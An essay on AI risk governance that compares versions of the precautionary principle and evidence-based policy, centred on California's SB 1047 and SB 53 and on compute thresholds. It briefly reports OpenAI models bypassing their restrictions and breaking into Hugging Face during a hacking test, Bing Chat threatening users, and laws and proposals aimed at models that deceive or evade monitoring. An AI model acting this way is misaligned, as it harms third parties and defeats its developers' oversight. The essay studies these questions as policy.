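People have called both maximin and minimax regret precautionary. Under minimax regret, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, with regret measured by how much better they could have done by choosing differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether adding a chemical would save it. The lake's death counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5.

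| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers by itself | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the better choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Under minimax regret, the better choice is to add the chemical, because the most anyone could regret adding it is 5, while the regret from doing nothing could reach 7 (if the chemical would have worked). Two cautious rules can therefore lead to opposite choices. A company deciding whether to give defenders a model that is very good at hacking faces a similar choice, since sharing the model might prevent attacks or make them worse.

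### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Both rules also need a complete list of outcomes, which nobody has for frontier AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this is the main limit on current risk analysis, because analysts can't debate the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has imagined. The paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, then assign probabilities and costs to them. This would turn some deep uncertainty into ordinary risk, though the paper accepts that some would remain.

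*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) deals with the outcomes that are still missing by grouping them into one unnamed "residual" possibility and giving it a weight. On one version of the rule, the safe option wins if

weight of the residual × the least by which the safe option does better there

is larger than the risky option's weighted advantage across all the outcomes that people have named. If that advantage is 5 and the residual has a weight of 0.1, the safe option must do better by at least 50 when something unforeseen happens.

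The formula gives no method for choosing the 0.1 or the 50, but it shows that the case for precaution here assumes most surprises are unpleasant. That seems reasonable for a new industrial chemical, since very few chemicals turn out to have highly beneficial side effects. It is less clearly reasonable for AI, where unplanned abilities have been useful as well as dangerous.

### Steel's consistency and efficiency tests

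Steel keeps the principle general but requires precautions to be proportional, which involves two tests. First, a precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends it must not also recommend against it. Second, people should choose the least costly of the consistent precautions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would find the right version of the principle by choosing a safety target, treating any failure to meet it as the harm, and then using the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice.

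For the drug-and-weapons model, the target might be to avoid any event that kills a million people. The least demanding knowledge condition would be that someone can describe a plausible way for this to happen. This version of the principle contradicts itself. It would rule out an unrestricted release, but it would also rule out withholding the model, since the model could plausibly have helped to stop a natural pandemic.

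One way to repair it is to demand stronger evidence, such as a trial in which the model helped real people with laboratory work. The principle would then recommend acting on whichever danger had that evidence, and if neither did, it would recommend nothing yet. The other way is to choose a different precaution. If the developer blocks dangerous requests from the public and gives vetted scientists full access, most of the work on vaccines can continue, so there is no longer a plausible path from the precaution to a million deaths. If this meets the target and has smaller downsides than the other consistent options, Steel's principle recommends it.

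This is the best reply to Sunstein because it uses his objection as a test. It concedes that restrictions can be as dangerous as the thing they restrict, and that the principle gives no answer until somebody has chosen a safety target, which is a value judgement. It also depends heavily on evidence, because a regulator applying the tests to a frontier model has to know roughly how well the safeguards work, what they cost and how competitors will respond.

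The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* similarly notes that critics accuse the precautionary principle of paralysing decisions, and that this criticism applies especially when senior government officials use it for yes-or-no choices. Steel's approach works much better for a long list of possible safeguards than for a vote on whether to ban something.

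The ALARP rule from the nuclear industry is another test of proportionality. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, suggests it for risks of human extinction. If analysts treat the severity of extinction as infinite, any chance of it produces an infinite risk, which no safety work can reduce. Under ALARP, they avoid this problem by judging only whether the next safeguard is worth its cost. But a developer could follow the rule perfectly and still run a risk that nobody should accept, so the rule also needs an upper limit on risk.

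### Taleb's restriction to ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb et al., 2014) instead keeps the required response very strict but greatly narrows the harms that trigger it. It argues that the principle should apply only when the potential harm is systemic, meaning that it spreads rather than staying in one place, and could end in "total irreversible ruin", such as human extinction. In those cases, whoever proposes the activity has to show with near-certainty that it is safe. In all other cases, people should use ordinary risk management.

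On this view, precaution is the wrong approach to most dangers, including most AI dangers. An attack on one hospital's network is terrible, but the damage is local and the hospital can recover. Even the Hugging Face incident would not justify precaution. An engineered pandemic might, because a virus spreads by itself, and a permanent loss of human control would.

Limiting the principle to risks of ruin answers much of Sunstein's objection, since slower drug development is a serious harm but not the end of humanity. However, someone who thinks advanced AI is our best protection against a future pandemic could claim that restricting it risks ruin too. The limit also doesn't settle whether a given model could contribute to ruin, which is what people disagree about.

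Taleb and his co-authors used genetically modified crops as a test case for the principle, but Sunstein now thinks this example looks "badly out of date". If careful people can mistake an ordinary technology for a ruinous one, a rule this strict could do a lot of damage when someone misapplies it.

A further problem affects every version with a minimum level of risk. Vredenburgh, writing about AI and existential risk, points out that the principle can give one answer for a single release and the opposite answer for a series of releases. Suppose that precaution begins at a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that each new model adds 0.1%. No release ever reaches the limit. But after 20 releases the total chance is

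1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%,

which is twice the limit. A regulator who looks at one model at a time would approve all 20, and one who looked at the whole series in advance would stop it about halfway through. Nothing in the principle says which regulator is right. Since developers release models every few months, the series seems the better thing to judge, but Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short view, as they have with climate change.

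### The proactionary and innovation principles

Opponents of precaution have proposed their own principles. The philosopher Max More's proactionary principle starts from people's freedom to innovate and requires anyone who wants a restriction to account for its harms, including lost opportunities. *Proactionary principle* (Curry, 2013) reproduces a list in which More argues that applying the precautionary principle means assuming the worst case, ignoring the benefits of technology, distracting people from established threats to health, and treating regulation as harmless.

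The innovation principle came from European industry. Since 2013 a group of companies has asked EU institutions to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider a new rule. Kaivanto notes that some people see this as an attempt by lobbyists to neutralise precaution, but that on a modest reading the principle only requires governments to consider all of a rule's drawbacks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, took a position as extreme as super-strong precaution when it wrote in 2019 that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's "concrete benefits".

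Holbrook and Briggle argue that the precautionary and proactionary principles are much closer in practice than they first appear. Kaivanto tries to show something similar for weak precaution and the weak innovation principle, using signal detection theory, which is the mathematics of deciding whether a noisy signal means anything. A regulator can make two mistakes, blocking a harmless technology or allowing a harmful one. What matters is the ratio of their expected costs:

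(chance it is harmless × cost of wrongly blocking it) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it).

Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of being harmful, that wrongly allowing it would cost $1 trillion and that wrongly blocking it would cost $2 billion. The expected cost of blocking it is $1.9 billion (95% of $2 billion), and the expected cost of allowing it is $50 billion (5% of $1 trillion), about 26 times as much. The regulator should therefore allow the model only after seeing evidence that is at least 26 times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is harmful.

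Very little evidence about AI is that strong. The laboratory trial with 153 novices had an inconclusive result, which was only about 1.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if AI doubled the odds of success. That is far too weak to change this regulator's mind.

In Kaivanto's model, the regulator should block the technology without waiting if the ratio is so low that no evidence scientists are likely to produce could change the decision, and allow it without waiting if the ratio is extremely high. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. This makes weak precaution and the weak innovation principle the two ends of one calculation. The model doesn't reconcile the strong forms, because their supporters will not trade safety or freedom for anything else.

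The model also explains well why the AI debate is so polarised. If people think that tests can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, the middle range disappears, and each person blocks or allows according to their own guess about the costs. Two people with different guesses will reach opposite conclusions with complete confidence, and new test results won't resolve their disagreement.

Nobody knows these costs for frontier AI. Regulators often handle uncertain products in a "sandbox", a small supervised trial that limits the damage while they learn what the costs are. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit general-purpose models badly, because nobody can credibly estimate the cost of a wrong decision about a model with so many possible uses. The calculation therefore shows that the two principles are compatible, but not which of them should decide a particular case.

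### Who should carry the burden of proof

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Drug approval puts that burden on the developer. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes how a company in the United States must test a new drug in laboratories and then in supervised human trials before the Food and Drug Administration allows it on the market, where surveillance continues. Under ordinary product liability, a company can usually sell a new kind of chair without prior approval. If the chair collapses and injures someone, that person has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

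Product liability is cheap and lets harmless products reach people quickly. The Science and Environmental Health Network objects that it gives new products the benefit of the doubt and leaves victims with the difficult task of proving harm. For AI, this could be very difficult, since an attacker may have used several models and deleted the records. Liability also works badly for catastrophes. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of being sued gives it far too little reason to be careful.

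Drug approval avoids these problems, but it relies on each drug having a fixed formula and a stated use. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may replace it within months. AEI, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, concludes that governments should regulate particular applications of language models instead of the models themselves. This makes sense for a medical chatbot, but it would not cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face incident, which had no application to regulate.

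Moving the burden of proof to the developer means little until someone also sets the standard of proof. Kaivanto puts "beyond a reasonable doubt" at more than 99%. A developer that was just over 99% sure its model wouldn't kill everyone would meet that standard, but the remaining risk of almost 1% would be far too high. A standard of 100% would ban every model forever. The standard has to depend on how severe the harm would be, and for the worst harms it may be higher than any test can reach. A developer could then meet it only by limiting what the model can do or who can use it.

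The burden of proof also affects how much evidence companies gather. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues that a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to gather evidence, whereas one whose product is presumed safe until proven otherwise may prefer not to look. This is a strong argument for putting at least part of the burden on AI developers, because they have the models, logs and computing power that outside critics lack.

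Arcuri would divide the burden of proof. Whoever wants a restriction should first bring some evidence, though not proof, that the activity could cause serious or irreversible harm. The developer then has to provide specified information before proceeding. If a model might help novices make a pathogen, for example, a critic could point to its high scores on expert laboratory questions, and the developer would then have to run a trial of an agreed size or add safeguards that work even if the danger is real. Product liability could still cover ordinary harms. The arrangement depends on someone other than the developer judging whether the evidence is good enough, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still make that decision about their own models.

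## Evidence-led governance and its versions

Almost everyone in AI policy says that rules should rest on evidence, including people who want opposite laws. They can all say it because "evidence-based AI policy" covers three different claims:

- Evidence-informed: rules should use the best evidence available.
- Evidence-first: governments should make no rule until there is strong evidence of harm.
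- Evidence-seeking: the first rules should make companies and governments produce evidence.

The evidence-informed claim is compatible with almost any policy. The main disagreement is over what to do when evidence is thin. In the pathogen example, the company's small trial couldn't show whether the model helped novices. An evidence-first regulator would leave the company alone until someone showed that the model helped them. An evidence-seeking regulator would make the company run a larger trial and report the result, without yet restricting the model.

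### Who holds each view, and what they count as evidence

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, takes the evidence-first view that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with ordinary computers. Marginal risk is worth measuring, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. But companies hold much of the information outsiders would need to measure it, so a government that waits for that evidence before making new rules may never get it.

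In a 2024 article, AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more careful position, writing that "highly committal policy" should have to meet a high standard of evidence. This leaves room for cheaper and more reversible rules when the evidence is weaker. In *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and co-authors argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, which combines the evidence-informed and evidence-seeking claims. Citing either article as an argument against every new AI law misrepresents it.

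Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. The report argues that the science of AI is too immature to give priority to randomised trials, as evidence-based policy in medicine often does. It counts prediction, modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm, and recommends several kinds of "evidence-generating policy".

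This definition makes a large practical difference because, if only observed harm counted, there would be no evidence of a catastrophe until it happened. Even a modest requirement for evidence would then rule out preventing one. Under the broader definition, the nine cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues count as evidence, though a simulation can reflect little more than its author's assumptions. A government that accepts modelling as evidence still has to decide how much weight to give each model, and the California report's definition includes no method for doing so.

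### The tobacco and fossil fuel precedents

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the fullest argument for evidence-seeking rules in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that the existing evidence about AI covers some risks poorly, so a government that waits for evidence will neglect those risks. They add that companies gain from the wait and that industries have used demands for proof to cause delay before. Because some rules can produce the missing evidence at low cost, they consider thin evidence a reason to pass those rules now.

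Casper and colleagues support the point about delay with quotations. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these next to a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed an AI bill. They hide what each quotation is about and invite readers to guess the subject of each.

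Calls for more evidence on AI risks closely resemble the tobacco industry's arguments, but the resemblance proves less than it seems to. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was denying evidence that already existed. For several AI risks the evidence is missing, and people who point this out may be right. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. By contrast, American products containing saccharin carried a cancer warning for more than 20 years before the government dropped it, and someone who had asked for better evidence at the start would look sensible today.

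The precedents do show that when an industry controls most of the research, it can keep asking for more research indefinitely and lose almost nothing by it. That describes frontier AI quite well. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including Meta's vice president for AI research, had ties to AI companies that the article didn't list. The article was later updated with a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The omission is a fair reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

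### Which risks researchers study

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why evidence about AI is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on why it happened. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily count how often a model insults a group of people, but showing that it associates the group with worse jobs takes far more work.

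There is no record of a new kind of failure until it first occurs. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth flight in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected warnings. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine safe flights are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Researchers' backgrounds and employers also influence what they study. Casper and colleagues cite a review of 100 influential machine learning papers in which values related to performance heavily outnumbered those related to users' rights or ethics. They also cite a finding that most computer science academics in one sample had at some point worked for or received funding from a large technology company. Western researchers who study fairness may test for racial bias but not think to test for caste bias.

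This is a convincing case that the evidence has gaps, but it doesn't show that the neglected risks are large. Some of AI's benefits are hard to measure too, and researchers who worry about catastrophe also choose what to study. Correcting for the bias requires finding out what the existing evidence misses, which is a better argument for collecting evidence than for assuming the worst.

### Rules about how developers work

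The proposal depends on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with a system, and process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because those can help produce the missing understanding.

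"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for rules that would help produce evidence about AI risks. These include a government AI institute, a register of frontier models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, reports on security and shutdown procedures, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting. Most of the goals would require developers to keep records and let others see them.

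Without a legal duty to document risks, a company has a reason not to write down what it knows. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe a possible design flaw in an email, since an opposing lawyer could show the email to a jury. If the law requires every developer to document its risks, a company can no longer protect itself by having no records. If courts can also compare those records with other developers', a careless company will look worse than its peers.

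Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against the 15 goals in February 2025. Counting up their assessments gives these totals:

| | Fully met | Partly met | Proposed only | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
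| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The only goal that Canada, the UK and the US had met was to set up an institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents. The totals give equal weight to a label on AI-generated pictures and a duty to report serious incidents. They also measure written law rather than the evidence it produced. They are nearly two years old, and the US row leaves out state laws passed since.

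Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that 15 duties would burden developers. They reply that the leading companies have already promised to do the most expensive things on the list. This reply is weaker for a small developer that has made no such promises. The second objection is that reporting duties would lead to restrictions. They reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the reports persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

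### Early rules are hard to undo

A process rule can create problems beyond paperwork because lawmakers have to decide what to require before they know what matters. Suppose a law requires a safety report before each release because its drafters assume that the danger starts at release. Companies hire staff to write the reports, auditors learn to check them, and other governments copy the text. If the danger turns out to come from models that companies use only internally, everyone who has adapted to the rule has a reason to resist changing it, and the public may wrongly think that someone is monitoring those models.

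This is a serious objection to evidence-seeking rules because it applies even when a rule restricts nothing. The California report also states that early choices "can create enduring path dependencies", but it includes companies' choices about how to design and connect their systems, which get harder to change while governments wait. It therefore recommends that governments assess the risks early and build in ways to revise their rules.

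The British researcher David Collingridge described this difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply but can't yet see which changes it needs. By the time its effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, planners laying out a city's first roads could easily leave space for trams, but they don't know how bad the traffic will be. Fifty years later, the traffic problem is clear, but buildings occupy the space the trams would need.

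Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched. In the "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues, a bad early policy can also become entrenched, so acting early does not necessarily keep options open.

Collingridge's own answer was trial and error, rather than banning new technologies or waiting. To limit the damage from errors, he recommended flexible designs, changes small enough to manage, many separate decision-makers, and a constant effort to learn quickly. This approach suits a model that a company can withdraw, but not a published set of weights or any error that could kill millions of people.

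### When a test is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when it pays to gather evidence first. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 100, in any unit. A precaution that costs 4 would prevent the loss, and a perfect test that costs 0.5 would show whether the model is dangerous. If the company goes ahead without testing, its average loss is

2% × 100 = 2.

If it takes the precaution without testing, it pays 4. If it tests first, it needs to pay for the precaution only in the 2% of cases in which the model is dangerous, so the average cost is

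0.5 + 2% × 4 = 0.58.

Testing is much cheaper than either alternative. After a free test, the precaution costs 0.08 on average, so the company should be willing to pay up to 1.92 for the test, the difference between 2 and 0.08. Economists call this amount the value of information. An evidence-first adviser who would otherwise go ahead and a precautionary adviser who would otherwise pay the 4 should both want the test.

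But the test is worthless if the harm comes before its result. The company then pays 0.5 and still has an average loss of 2, for a total of 2.5. More generally, if q is the chance that the harm from a dangerous model would come before the result, testing first costs

0.58 + 1.92q.

This is less than 2 only if q is below about 74%. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest in that range, because requiring the test early lowers q. An evidence-first government raises q if it waits for somebody else to produce the evidence.

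The company could also take the precaution while it waits. If that costs 0.4 until the result arrives, and the remaining 3.6 only if the model is dangerous, the total is

0.5 + 0.4 + 2% × 3.6 ≈ 0.97.

That is more than 0.58, but the company no longer has to worry about the harm coming first. By this calculation, a temporary restriction is the better plan if q is above about 20%, even for someone with no special fear of catastrophe, as long as a useful result is coming.

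Real tests are much less reliable than this one. If the test caught a dangerous model only 36% of the time (the laboratory trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds) and raised a false alarm 5% of the time, testing first would cost about 2.005, slightly more than skipping the test. Requiring every developer to run a weak test could therefore produce a lot of documents with almost no value. A test is also worth nothing if its result couldn't change the decision, for example because the government would refuse to act on it.

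### The veto of SB 1047

California has tried more than one version of evidence-led policy in a short time. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Among other things, it would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down. Mission Local reports that eight of California's members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". They argued in their letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models.

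Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His message said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science, but also that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill applied to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. Someone who wanted a different rule immediately could make the same objections, so the letter from Congress is a much clearer example of the evidence-first view.

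Anyone who holds that view has to say what would count as enough evidence. Two years after the letter, models had broken into the systems of outside organisations, but AI had not caused mass casualties. Someone who requires evidence of the catastrophe itself could repeat the letter's argument unchanged today, while someone who accepts evidence of a serious hazard would have to treat the events of summer 2026 as a reason to act.

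### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked for the California report, which came out in June 2025. The next month, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. It defines that risk as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026). Developers may not mislead people about whether they are complying, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who report dangers. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft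 required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model, while SB 1047 required them to keep the ability to do so.

SB 53 is therefore almost entirely a process rule. It restricts a company only as much as the company's own framework does. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) call its contents "evidence-generating transparency measures" in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

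Critics attacked SB 53 from both sides. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports a worry that the requirements could burden developers and slow innovation. Advocates of stricter rules complained that nobody would check whether companies told the truth. The earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, but the final law does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

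An early dispute fits that prediction. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards against model misbehaviour that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, but it disputed the accusation. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published a framework, which counts in the law's favour. But the group had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish about the safeguards.

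### Why the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law

SB 53, a law meant to generate evidence about dangerous AI, had its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. A law with that purpose should cover such incidents. The public learned the details because OpenAI volunteered them.

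Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how this could happen. The law defines four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

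It is unclear whether the incident met all of those conditions. The models bypassed their restrictions, but perhaps without trying to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The higher risk of catastrophe was probably the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. To know whether it must report an incident, a company would have to answer questions that the report is supposed to help answer.

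Arnold and Llerena found that even when an incident must be reported, the law requires little more than a date and a short summary. They suggest requiring reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or security failures, even if no one is harmed. They would also give an agency the power to investigate and to adjust the definition of a reportable event. To keep costs down, companies could report less urgent events periodically and in confidence.

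This is good evidence for the objection that early rules contain mistaken assumptions. SB 53's drafters assumed that the incidents worth knowing about would involve injury or deception. New York and Illinois then passed laws with the same definition, so three legislatures would now have to change it. It is weaker evidence that California should have waited. If the state had passed nothing, OpenAI still wouldn't have had to report the incident, and fewer people would have noticed the gap in reporting requirements.

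### Models below the compute threshold

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The California report calls thresholds like this "often imperfect but necessary". A developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model, without needing agreement on what the model can do. But the threshold works only if models trained with more computation are reliably more capable.

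On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these included models that set new performance records, and Kaplan credited better algorithms. Willison (2025) had earlier relayed Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model.

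The law may still cover some leading models despite the disclosure. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. But a commenter there points out that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. Other companies keep their figures secret, so outsiders can't tell how many capable models fall below it.

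Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process rules on the grounds that a mistake only gives some company unnecessary paperwork. Their defence covers only the mistake of including a harmless model. Kaplan's figures show that a threshold can also miss a capable one, and then the government doesn't receive the evidence the law was meant to produce. Newsom's 2024 complaint about laws aimed at the largest models seems stronger after this disclosure, although he signed such a law a year later.

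Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also blamed the 10²⁶ threshold for the law's failure to cover the Hugging Face incident, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Arnold and Llerena blame the definition of an incident. Both could be right, since the law applies only if an event involves a covered model and meets the definition. A legislature that corrected only one could leave the next such incident outside the law.

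Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The investor David Sacks objects that a federal bill with that threshold would eventually cover many start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A law can reduce that problem by adding a revenue condition, as SB 53 does when it reserves some duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, a small company with a dangerous model would then escape them.

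Lowering the threshold also works only for a while. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would then work for about 20 months, because 4 to the power of 1.66 is about 10, and 1.66 years is about 20 months. After that, developers could train equally capable models below the new threshold.

Other simple measures have similar problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, according to Radar Digital. A limit based on loss alone would have applied equally to all three, and could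 push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new models.

Test-based measures track the harms people fear more closely than compute does, but a model may recognise the tests or a developer may run them badly. A reasonable compromise is to use a low compute threshold to decide who has to test and report, and the results to decide what else they must do. Developers of harmless models above the threshold would then have to do some testing, but the rules would not equate compute with danger.

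### California's next step

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, with Scott Singer as lead writer. The guide finds that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have become "serious, documented concerns". It calls the law a critical first step but says California still needs better evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. It also warns that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports will shape the state's approach for years.

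Several of the guide's writers also worked on the California report, so they are partly assessing an approach they helped design. The guide discloses that one of them has since joined Anthropic and that an adviser has joined OpenAI. Its list of gaps is more persuasive than its praise, because the approach's designers had little reason to exaggerate the gaps.

Eight days later Newsom's office published recommendations that go well beyond reporting. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout development. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. Newsom had already signed two laws to establish independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors, but the new powers were still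 only recommendations. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that even OpenAI wanted a tougher law by then.

Supporters of the evidence-first view can say that policy should develop this way. California declined to impose heavy duties in 2024, real incidents followed, and the state began to consider stronger powers, without having restricted anyone based on a guess. But this sequence depended on luck. The first major incident was mild enough to learn from, and OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it, although the law didn't require OpenAI to. An evidence-seeking law should have required such disclosure, and SB 53 will do so only if California changes both what companies must report and which models the law covers.

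## Why ordinary risk processes can miss rare severe harms

California could consider stronger powers after the Hugging Face incident because the incident left everyone able to respond. Some harms would not. A rare severe risk is a harm with low or unknown probability whose damage would be catastrophic or irreversible. Many people who worry about frontier AI think that the standard process of identifying, analysing and reducing risks handles such harms badly, even when competent people run it. Their argument has four premises:

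1. Rare severe harms leave no track record from which to estimate them.
2. Common scoring tools rank them too low.
3. Institutions and voters neglect them.
4. Nobody can learn from an irreversible harm by letting it happen once.

If these premises are right, an organisation that follows an ordinary process will underweight its worst risks unless it deliberately corrects for this. Each premise gives that conclusion some support on its own, but they are not equally strong.

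### No track record

When a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. *Dark Speculation* points out that analysts of frontier AI often don't know how often a catastrophe would happen or how much harm it would do, and can't list the possible events. The paper sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Estimates based on past losses cover only the first kind, and relying on them is known as the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet.

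Missing incident data already affects business decisions. According to EconoFact, insurers are often not confident that they can cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable record of incidents to help them predict the risk.

A short record without accidents can also mislead, as the space shuttle's did. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts that NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle on any launch, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle fleet had completed 24 missions without a loss. If the engineers were right, the chance of such a run was still 79% (0.99 multiplied by itself 24 times), so the record was almost no evidence for the managers' figure over the engineers'. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster,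 a rate of about 1 in 68.

This premise is much stronger for some AI risks than for others. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the cause would be new, but epidemiologists have plenty of data on the damage pandemics do. Analysts can also break a cyberattack into steps and find data on some of them, as Murray and colleagues did. For a permanent loss of human control, analysts have no record of either the cause or the damage.

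### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table in which an assessor scores each harm for likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the scores to get a priority. The EU's Code of Practice allows AI companies to present their risks this way. Suppose an organisation compares a fairly common accident with a rare catastrophe:

| | Chance per year | Deaths | Likelihood × severity | Expected deaths per year |
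|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1 in 10 | 10 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | 10,000 |

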